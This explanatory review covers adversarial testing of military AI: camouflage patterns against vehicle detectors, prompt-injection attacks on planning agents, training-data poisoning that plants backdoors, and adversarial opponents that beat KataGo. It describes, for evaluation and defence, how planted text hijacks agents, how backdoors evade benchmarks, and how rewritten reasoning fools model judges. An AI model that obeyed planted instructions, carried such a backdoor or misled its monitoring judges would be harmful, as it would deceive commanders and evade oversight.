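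In that trial, Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames of cars with patterns in the street, but at 25 frames a second this is only about three minutes of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence comes from a handful of placements. A lower confidence score also doesn't always mean a missed car, because the system still reports any car that scores above its threshold.

The real footage covers sun and shade but no rain, fog or snow, which Woo and Lee added digitally. Simulated weather lowered the detector's mean average precision on unaltered cars from 56 to 34 per cent. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms, and the mean is the average across object classes. Including such weather in T did not produce consistently stronger patterns.

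### Full-size cars, scale models and clothing

The most substantial recent trial with a real vehicle concerns self-driving cars. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that merge six camera views into one map of the surroundings. They covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and collected 150 samples each of the car in normal paint, with their pattern and with a rival pattern.

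Lyu and colleagues measured how often a model that had detected the car in normal paint failed to detect it under the pattern. The rate was 50 per cent for the model they had used to design the pattern, and between 42 and 64 per cent for three others. The rival pattern, designed for single-camera detectors, achieved 29 to 43 per cent. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues' pattern had cut the first model's average precision from 0.618 to 0.191. Because this is a different measure, comparing the two results does not give the size of the loss between simulation and reality. Lyu and colleagues name lighting and distortion of the printed sheets as causes of such a gap, but they have not measured either.

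The pattern worked best against a model it was not designed for. That model may be weaker, or any strange covering may make a car harder to recognise. The trial did not include a random pattern on the same Audi, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Much other recent work uses scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent on a 1:18 vehicle, and attributes the drop from its simulation results mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *R-PGA* (2026) and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto 3D-printed cars and photographed them with a phone. A 1:24 car at 2.5 metres looks as large as a real one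 at 60 metres, so these tests cover viewing angle and colour, but they leave out haze, vibration and the difficulty of fitting a pattern to a real vehicle.

The weakest designs have no baseline. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed a person in printed clothing from a drone and counted each frame in which a detector missed the person as a success. They present the physical results as a chart, without a frame count or a comparison with ordinary clothes. Detectors sometimes miss small, distant people anyway, so a reader can't tell how many of the misses the clothing caused.

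### The APRICOT photographs

Physical trials are expensive and hard to repeat. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government, therefore built *APRICOT*, a public collection of photographed patches. The programme page for *GARD*, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lists the collection among its tools for reproducible research on physical attacks.

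APRICOT is a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took the photographs on mobile phones in public places, choosing their own distances and angles. Each patch is about 25 centimetres across and was designed to make one of three detectors report something that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. The collection therefore tests for false alarms rather than the missed objects measured in the vehicle trials.

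Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object overlapping it with a confidence above 0.30. They also counted how often the report named the intended object. These are the rates for patches used against the detector they were designed for:

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
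|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and photography may not account for the whole drop, because the patches also differed in size. They filled 5 to 25 per cent of the image in the digital test, but usually about 2 per cent in the photographs. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the rate for the intended object was higher in photographs (15 per cent) than in the digital test (7 per cent), but the rate for any object still fell from 80 to 41 per cent. A fair estimate of the loss from printing and photography needs patches of the same apparent size in both tests.

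The photographs include no random patterns. In the digital test, detectors often called square patches kites and round ones doughnuts, so a bright square with no adversarial design might also have caused some of the "any object" reports. A defence experiment in the same paper suggests the same. A detector trained to spot adversarial patches found those in APRICOT with an average precision of 94.3 per cent, but one trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6 per cent. Both had probably learned to find brightly textured shapes, so an enemy could avoid such a defence by using duller colours.

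APRICOT's development set contains photographs of six patches, and its test set contains photographs of the other 54, taken by different people. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches, which help researchers test defences that locate and remove patches. For a military tester, the collection is more useful for comparing such defences than for measuring a new detector, because the patches are fixed and were designed for three older models, and the volunteers photographed them from the ground.

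### Infrared, radar and radio signals

An infrared camera records heat radiation, so an attacker has to change how strongly a surface radiates. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting metallic stickers on real Mercedes cars and filming them with an infrared camera from various angles and distances in several scenes. The detector missed the car in 91.49 per cent of cases with the designed stickers, 6.21 per cent with random shapes and 0.66 per cent with no stickers. The designed stickers were only slightly more effective in simulation, where the detector missed the car in 96.31 per cent of cases. However, the detector was a white-box model trained on road scenes, not a military seeker looking down from the air.

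Most other infrared tests have involved detecting people. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier trials with boards and clothing. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 92.59 per cent in physical tests on pedestrian detectors.

For synthetic aperture radar, the evidence still comes from simulation. The simulation by Lemeire and colleagues calculates the echo from each reflector and forms an image using the same processing steps as a real radar. This is more realistic than editing the finished image, but it can't show how well the attack works with badly placed reflectors or unexpected echoes from the ground. A flight trial should also include the same reflectors in random positions, because any bright reflector near a tank changes its radar image.

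Radio-signal classifiers identify a signal's modulation, the way the sender varies a radio wave to carry data. An eavesdropper usually needs to know the modulation to recover a message. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) describes a military scenario in which the enemy adds a small disturbance to its own transmissions so that the eavesdropper's classifier gets the modulation wrong. Its experiment uses stored samples from a public data set. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) likewise applies gradient attacks to the classifier's input samples.

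Tests that alter stored samples leave out the distortion added by the transmitter, the air and the receiver. The difficulty of a real attack also depends on who the attacker is. *Conformal Shield* (2024) describes an outsider who intercepts a signal, computes a disturbance and relays the result in perfect synchrony, and calls this an ideal scenario. An enemy altering its own transmissions does not need to intercept a signal, but its own receivers must still be able to read the altered one. The stored-data results show that the classifiers are sensitive to small changes. A test over the air would have to show that those changes survive transmission, with random noise of the same power as the natural control.

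### Control conditions for a field trial

A success rate for one pattern means little by itself. A sound trial of the drone detector would film the same vehicle in four conditions:

1. Unaltered, to find out how often the detector misses it anyway.
2. With a random pattern of the same size, material and colours in the same place, to measure the effect of covering part of the vehicle.
3. Under ordinary camouflage netting, to measure what an enemy could achieve without knowing that a model was in use.
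4. With the adversarial pattern.

In an invented example, the drone makes 100 separate passes in each condition and misses the vehicle 10, 30, 45 and 60 times. The adversarial design accounts for only 30 points of the 60 per cent attack success rate that a report could state, because the random pattern also causes 30 misses. The design's advantage over netting is 15 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the trial is only weak evidence that it works better than netting.

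Each pass has to be a separate approach, because 100 frames from one approach would all share the same light and angle. Testers should also rotate the conditions through the day. If they film the netting at noon and the adversarial pattern at dusk, they can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the light. They should fix the model version and the reporting threshold before the first pass.

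An attacker who wants to cause false alarms could use an ordinary decoy, such as an inflatable tank, instead of an adversarial panel. The trial would then compare how often the detector reports a vehicle at the decoy, at an adversarial panel, at a random panel and on empty ground.

### Whether ordinary means work as well

Armies already have nets, paint and decoys, which work without any knowledge of the enemy's software. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether adversarial patterns add anything. The experiments with a random control give a partial answer:

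| Experiment | Measure | Unaltered | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof panel, digital | Mean average precision | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, woodland-style clothing, digital | Average precision | – | 60% | 29% |
| Zhu and colleagues, YOLOv3, simulated infrared | Cars missed | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, real infrared | Cars missed | 0.7% | 6% | 91% |

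In the first row, the random panel accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. An enemy with no knowledge of the model could cause that much loss with any busy pattern of the right size. On the real cars in the last row, random shapes had almost no effect, and the adversarial design caused nearly all of the loss. In the two simulated infrared tests, which used the same car, random shapes raised the share of missed cars by 25 points with the YOLOv3 detector but only 16 with Faster R-CNN. Testers therefore have to measure how much an adversarial design adds over a random pattern for each detector and sensor.

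The clothing experiment comes closest to a test against ordinary camouflage, because its random patterns use the colours and splinter shapes of military cloth. Optimising how the shapes were arranged, without changing the colours, roughly halved the detector's score. But both the random and the optimised clothing were digital and shown on computer-generated people, and no army had designed the random patterns as camouflage.

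Real camouflage might do better than a random pattern. The same paper describes work by Van der Burg and colleagues (2025), who used standard detectors in place of human observers to judge camouflage, although the two gave different results at close range. If detectors and people find similar things hard to see, a good net should hinder both. Du, Lyu and Zhu and their colleagues compared their patterns with normal paint, random patterns or rival designs, but not with nets or decoys, so it is still unclear whether the patterns would protect real vehicles better than nets or decoys do.

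Testers need to include a netting condition whether or not nets work as well as adversarial patterns, but the answer affects which threat is more urgent. If nets work as well, any enemy can already defeat the detector, even one that has never captured a drone. If they don't, the model's parameters and any lost drones are more useful to the enemy, and protecting them deserves more money.

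## Testing language models and AI agents for command work

A planning agent in a headquarters works from intelligence reports, messages and database entries, so an enemy can attack it by getting text or data into these sources. Tests that alter an image's pixels limit the size of the change because a slightly altered picture of a truck still shows a truck. Text has no equivalent limit, because adding "not" to an order reverses its meaning, while ten harmless extra pages in a captured document should make no difference to the agent's plan.

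Testers limit the attacker's access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which each attacker controlled one passage in a single email, file or web page. The attacker could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to cause, but had only one turn per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues consider that these conditions favor the attacker more than real ones would, because an outsider would rarely see the conversation. But the contest leaves out attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

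The harm may also come much later than the attack. A detector's wrong label appears at once, but an agent might store a false statement on Monday, produce sensible-looking output for days, and then leave a unit out of a plan on Thursday because of it.

### Model, agent and deployed system

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The announcement promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine how much such testing can establish. They distinguish three levels:

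- The model interprets text, reasons and selects actions.
- The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the software loop that runs them.
- The deployed system is a group of agents together with their operators and the organisation around them.

Even two tests at the same level can give very different results. Cisco tested 15 models through conversation alone. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.7 per cent of the time over several. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded more often with a single message (64.9 per cent) than over several (30.9 per cent).

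An agent's tools also affect how vulnerable it is to prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

Combining models adds another risk. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each gave unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Separate tests of two models can therefore miss what they do together, although the 43 per cent figure doesn't apply to a planning staff's agents, because the attacker chose the combination.

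### Prompt-injection tests

AgentDojo, a public test, gives an agent everyday tasks such as booking travel and plants hostile text in the data that its tools return. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the test measures both how well the agent does its tasks and how well it resists hijacking. Both measures are necessary because an agent that refused to read anything would be secure but unable to do its tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter that blocked most attacks by discarding suspicious documents, but the agent using it completed only 16.19 per cent of its assigned tasks under attack.

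In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because participants could experiment before submitting an attack for judging, the success rate among submitted attacks was 12.8 per cent. NIST stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once, which may matter more to an enemy than the average success rate.

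The contest now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Newer models do better on related tests. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a robustness of 99.99 per cent to direct injection and 97.13 per cent to indirect injection.

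Attacks are much more likely to succeed when attackers can repeat them. In US government experiments, repetition raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, according to the software company Weights & Biases. Against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the rate rose from 17.8 per cent after one attempt to 78.6 per cent after 200. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 99 per cent by the 24th. Some cases evidently resist attack far better than others, and testers can identify them only by reporting each task separately, as NIST also recommends.

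The position and wording of the hostile text also matter. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) ran 460 trials on two small models and found that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67 per cent of the successful attacks. A test that plants hostile text only there would therefore miss the other third. *NetInjectBench* (2026) compares weak and strong attacks on agents that manage computer networks. With a safety instruction in the prompt, the rate of unsafe actions was 13 per cent under weak attacks and 38 per cent under strong ones. A fixed list of permitted actions held the rate to 5 per cent overall.

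### Counting findings in a Pentagon pilot

The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a crowdsourced test of AI in military medicine for the Pentagon's CDAO, as part of the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that they found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. DefenseScoop calls the exercise the programme's latest pilot. The programme uses crowds because they bring in a large volume of data and a variety of people, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

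Clinicians can spot a dangerous summary that a security specialist would pass. But a failure rate cannot be calculated from the 800 findings, because they have no denominator. The total also mixes biases with vulnerabilities and may count the same fault more than once. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working injections and another found 4,282. A model retrained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 difficult tasks at worst, against 11 of 40 for a model retrained on the smaller one. The researchers suspect that many of the 7,132 were rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

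The Pentagon expects the pilot to yield benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). These data sets may prove more useful than the pilot's immediate findings, because they would let evaluators run the same cases on every candidate.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. For each practice they asked what it takes for granted about the test article. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

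| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent devises new actions to reach its goal |
| | They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses sources while it runs |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
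| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole much as it did alone | Agents exchange free text that no tester wrote |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in in time | The agent's actions are faster, more numerous and harder to follow |

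Richard and colleagues base this argument on the design of agents, the wording of test documents and interviews with a dozen experts. They ran no tests and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, so a commander can't learn from the review how often an ordinary test would mislead.

How badly the assumptions fail also depends on the agent. A buyer could wipe the agent's memory after each task and keep its list of tools fixed. Several of the assumptions would then hold again, but the agent would be less useful. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. The officer coming on watch relies on what the agent has stored from the previous watch, so wiping its memory would remove much of the reason for having it.

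### A planning agent and a false report

In another of the review's scenarios, an agent receives a campaign objective and drafts courses of action over a long planning cycle. It keeps earlier options in memory and adjusts its priorities as the enemy moves or the weather changes. It delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents, then merges their answers into one plan.

Two staffs who give this system the same problem may receive different plans, even though neither has made a mistake. The three subagents' work can also conflict even when each part is sound. For example, the supply plan may place a brigade in one town on the second day while the strike plan places it in another. Testing each subagent separately could not find this fault, because it exists only in the merged plan. Staff officers might once have noticed it when they talked to one another, but the agent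 now does that coordination.

Suppose an enemy plants a false report that a bridge has collapsed. (This example and the test figures below are invented.) The supply subagent sends its convoys by a longer road, so they arrive on the fourth day instead of the second. The orchestrating agent receives the new date but not the report that caused the delay, and it postpones the attack.

No agent has obeyed a hostile instruction or used a forbidden tool, so a benchmark that checks only for hijacked actions would record no failure. If the bridge really is down, the plan is correct. To detect the harm, testers need to know what the system would have planned without the report.

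### Paired contexts and repeated runs

Testers can check whether planted material changes the plan by running the same task in two contexts that differ only in that material. A third context should contain a true report of similar length from the same source, since any extra document may change the plan. This true report serves the same purpose as the random pattern in a camouflage trial.

One run in each context isn't enough to measure the effect of a false report. Suppose that in 20 runs each, the planning system postpones the attack twice with the original documents, three times with the true report added and 11 times with the false one added. The false report raises the postponement rate by 40 percentage points compared with the true one, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 27 points. At these rates, testers who ran each context only once would see a postponement with the false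 report and none with the true one less than half the time.

Richard and colleagues recommend holding the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed across such runs. Testers should then repeat the set from several starting memories, because an agent in the third week of a campaign will have accumulated material that a fresh copy lacks. Many published comparisons neglect the variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite work showing that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation.

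*INFUSE* (2026) applies the paired design to prompt injection, running the same tasks with and without an attack. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini's task success fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent when a language model judged the results, and from 37.5 to 31.7 per cent when automatic checks were used. Both methods showed a drop, but their success rates without an attack differed by 40 points.

For military agents, Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test of whether manipulated context changes an agent's understanding of its orders. Operators write N instructions and record what each one means. A red team then supplies misleading context, and testers compare the agent's reading with the recorded meaning:

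score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ d(intended meaning, agent's reading)

Here d runs from 0 for identical meanings to 1 for completely different ones. An average can hide the worst cases. If an agent reads 95 of 100 instructions perfectly and gets the other five completely wrong, it scores 0.95, but an agent that misreads all 100 slightly can get the same score. Testers should also report the largest distances and the score on the same instructions in clean context.

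Sahoo adds a ratio for corrections, which divides the change in behaviour after an order by the change the operator intended. In an illustrative mission, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order, which would be enough to pass a test that checked only for acknowledgement, but it moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4.

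### Scoring whole action sequences

An agent's final answer may hide the damage done by an attack. In one contest scenario, a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which looks ordinary to the user. Dziemian and colleagues used program code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to judge whether its reply hid the attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it met both conditions. A military tester may prefer to count every harmful action, since a plan can do damage whether or not an officer later learns why.

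A planning agent's score has to cover the sources it consulted, the order of its actions and any step it can't undo. It should also cover whether its plan is lawful. *WARBENCH* (2026) notes that tests of military language models mostly measure tactical success, and warns that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground can encourage plans based on attrition.

Language models are convenient judges of long records, but an enemy may be able to influence them as well. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges for exploration and sorting cases, not for certification. Ordinary code can check the log against exact rules, such as "no tasking order without an officer's approval".

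### People alone, AI alone and both together

An officer may catch the false bridge report, or may trust it more because it appears in a polished plan. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) treats language models as support for people who remain accountable, and argues that accuracy alone is too narrow a test. A fuller trial would randomly assign planning problems to officers working alone, the agent working alone, and officers using the agent. Each would receive both clean and manipulated documents, and no officer would see the same problem twice.

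Testers can easily leave out the officers-only arrangement, but it changes the conclusion. In a hypothetical test, the false report distorts 30 of 100 plans by officers alone, 55 by the agent alone and 45 by officers using the agent. A tester who had only the last two figures could conclude that human review made the agent safer, but would miss that the agent made the officers easier to deceive. The officers might still prefer to use the agent if it gave them much better plans on clean documents.

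Approval rates are a poor substitute for this trial. As Richard and colleagues point out, approvals rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when officers stop checking. Testers can distinguish the two causes by mixing plans with known faults in with the good ones and counting how many of the faulty plans officers reject.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim that a command agent will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims, covering every group except supervisability, which they leave to research on human operators:

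| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one bounded role | Scenarios sampled from stated conditions | Battlefields are harder to specify than roads |
| Testers can recognise a bad action sequence | Step-by-step scoring | Labelling is costly and model judges are unreliable |
| Software checks dangerous actions before they happen | Rules enforced between model and tools | Mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
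| Testers can tell changed behaviour from noise | Repeated runs and monitoring | Good averages can hide local instability |
| Testers can explain the change | Logs, replays and altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every affected memory in time | Tracing and repair of derived memories | Damage builds up before the repair finishes |
| Evidence about parts holds for the whole | Tests of different arrangements of agents | Tests cover only the chosen scenarios |
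| Testers can observe messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard handover formats are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Known faults planted along the chain | Checks miss well-formed but false content |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Monitoring for gradual change | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

They consider the first four the most recoverable, provided the methods mature. The third looks strongest for a buyer today, because a rule can block a dangerous action without anyone understanding why the agent attempted it. However, it would not stop the planning agent from postponing an attack, since that is a legitimate recommendation.

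### Poisoned training documents

In every test so far, the attacker acts after training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much training text an attacker would have to control to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

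The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

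ExecutiveGov extends the finding to a model "of any size" and links it to the commercial models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and their backdoor produced gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor.

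In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The largest model still produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of prompts containing an ordinary-looking trigger. For a rare trigger planted in text the agent reads, the figure was 10.5 per cent.

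At the average document length Souly and colleagues used, 0.1 per cent of Hu and colleagues' data would be about 60,000 documents, far more than 250. Some attacks succeeded at 0.0005 per cent, or about 300 documents, so a small number of poisoned documents may be enough to cause an occasional harmful action as well as gibberish.

Tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. Tests using paired contexts would also miss the backdoor unless one of the contexts contained the trigger. A military buyer therefore needs a safeguard outside the model that blocks unapproved commands, as well as checks on where the training text came from.

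## Testing learned flight and vehicle controllers

A flight controller's mistake affects its later commands within seconds, because each command changes the next measurement. A single poor command rarely does harm, but harm becomes more likely if the next few commands don't correct it.

Suppose a drone accelerates sideways by 0.1 metres per second squared more than it should. If nothing corrects the error, the drone is ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 metres off course after 10 seconds and 20 metres after 20 seconds. A good controller removes the drift almost at once, but a bad one may overcorrect and make the drone swing further each time.

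*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case. The program it tested flew a simulated F-16 in dogfights and sent 50 commands per simulated second. When the program ran on a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about 0.000001. A fight could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 commands, and the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the program with truncated inputs and commands. Tests of a controller therefore need to cover the computer it runs on as well as the model.

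Testers also can't try every sequence of events. Even if the wind could take only two values in each of 50 one-second steps, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, more than a thousand trillion.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers could simulate random weather and traffic and wait for a failure, but a good controller might fail only once in millions of runs. Adaptive stress testing uses a second program to search for failures, and rewards it for finding likely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method has four steps:

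1. Testers build a simulator that contains the system under test, its surroundings and a model of how probable each disturbance is. For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed, with probabilities learned from US radar records.
2. They define a failure. Here it was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.
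3. The search program chooses a disturbance at each time step until the run ends.
4. It receives a score for the run, and uses the score to choose better disturbances in the next one.

The score for a run is

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ends in a failure, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it doesn't

Here xₜ is the disturbance at time t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, p is the probability of that disturbance in that state, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty d guides the search before it finds a failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000.

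Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search reports the most probable of the failures it finds. For example, one failure might need three unusual turns, each with a probability of 0.05, and another might need a single violent dive with a probability of 0.00001. The three turns together have a probability of 0.000125 and add −9.0 to the score, while the dive adds −11.5, so the search reports the failure with the turns.

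Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software and could not read its internal state, so they controlled the simulator's random-number seeds and replayed the same seeds to return to a promising moment. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the method can also test neural networks because it does not need access to a system's internal state. Lee and colleagues cite its use on self-driving cars.

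The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In one failure, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft, back toward it. In some three-aircraft failures, the system's pairwise messages conflicted, and it instructed all three pilots to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of that fault and were working on it.

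Lee and colleagues began with encounters that were likely to become dangerous and searched for the worst outcome, so the 18 per cent is not a collision rate. Other researchers had estimated risk by running large numbers of random encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with its predecessor, TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for cases in which only one failed. Of 27,000 simulated paths, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the search, 39 ended in a near-collision with TCAS only. A drone developer could use the same comparison after retraining a controller to find situations that the old version handled but the new one doesn't.

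The probability model works better for weather and careless pilots than for enemies. In some of the failures, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely because pilots don't normally fly that way, but a hostile pilot might do it on purpose. Testers of a combat drone would need to replace the probabilities with limits on what an enemy aircraft can do.

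*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares, in simulation, a learned controller with a baseline design when the aircraft's aerodynamics differ from the expected values. Both controllers did worse when a trained adversary chose the differences than when they were chosen at random. According to the paper, the results depend on the particular tuning and may not be general.

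### Opponents trained to beat one controller

A controller's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one fixed policy, the victim. It affects the victim's inputs only by acting in their shared environment, unlike a pixel attack, which edits those inputs directly.

Early experiments used simulated humanoids. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an attacker that learned to place its body in positions that made the victim move badly. In a sumo game, where falling over meant losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the victim, the victim did worse against normal opponents but much better against the adversarial one.

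Those humanoids were not especially skilled, so a better-trained victim might have resisted. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and learned only from its own moves.

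The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too soon, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against ending the game early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring.

The second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Amateur players could beat this attacker, so general skill at Go does not explain its wins. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring of stones, so a safeguard that relied on this estimate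 would have reacted too late.

Training the second attacker took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, but a person could use its trick without computer help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. This stopped the existing attacker almost completely, but after further training the attacker won 47 per cent of games against a version with strong look-ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers:

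| Defence | Attacker's main reported win rate | Win rate when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% | 78% |

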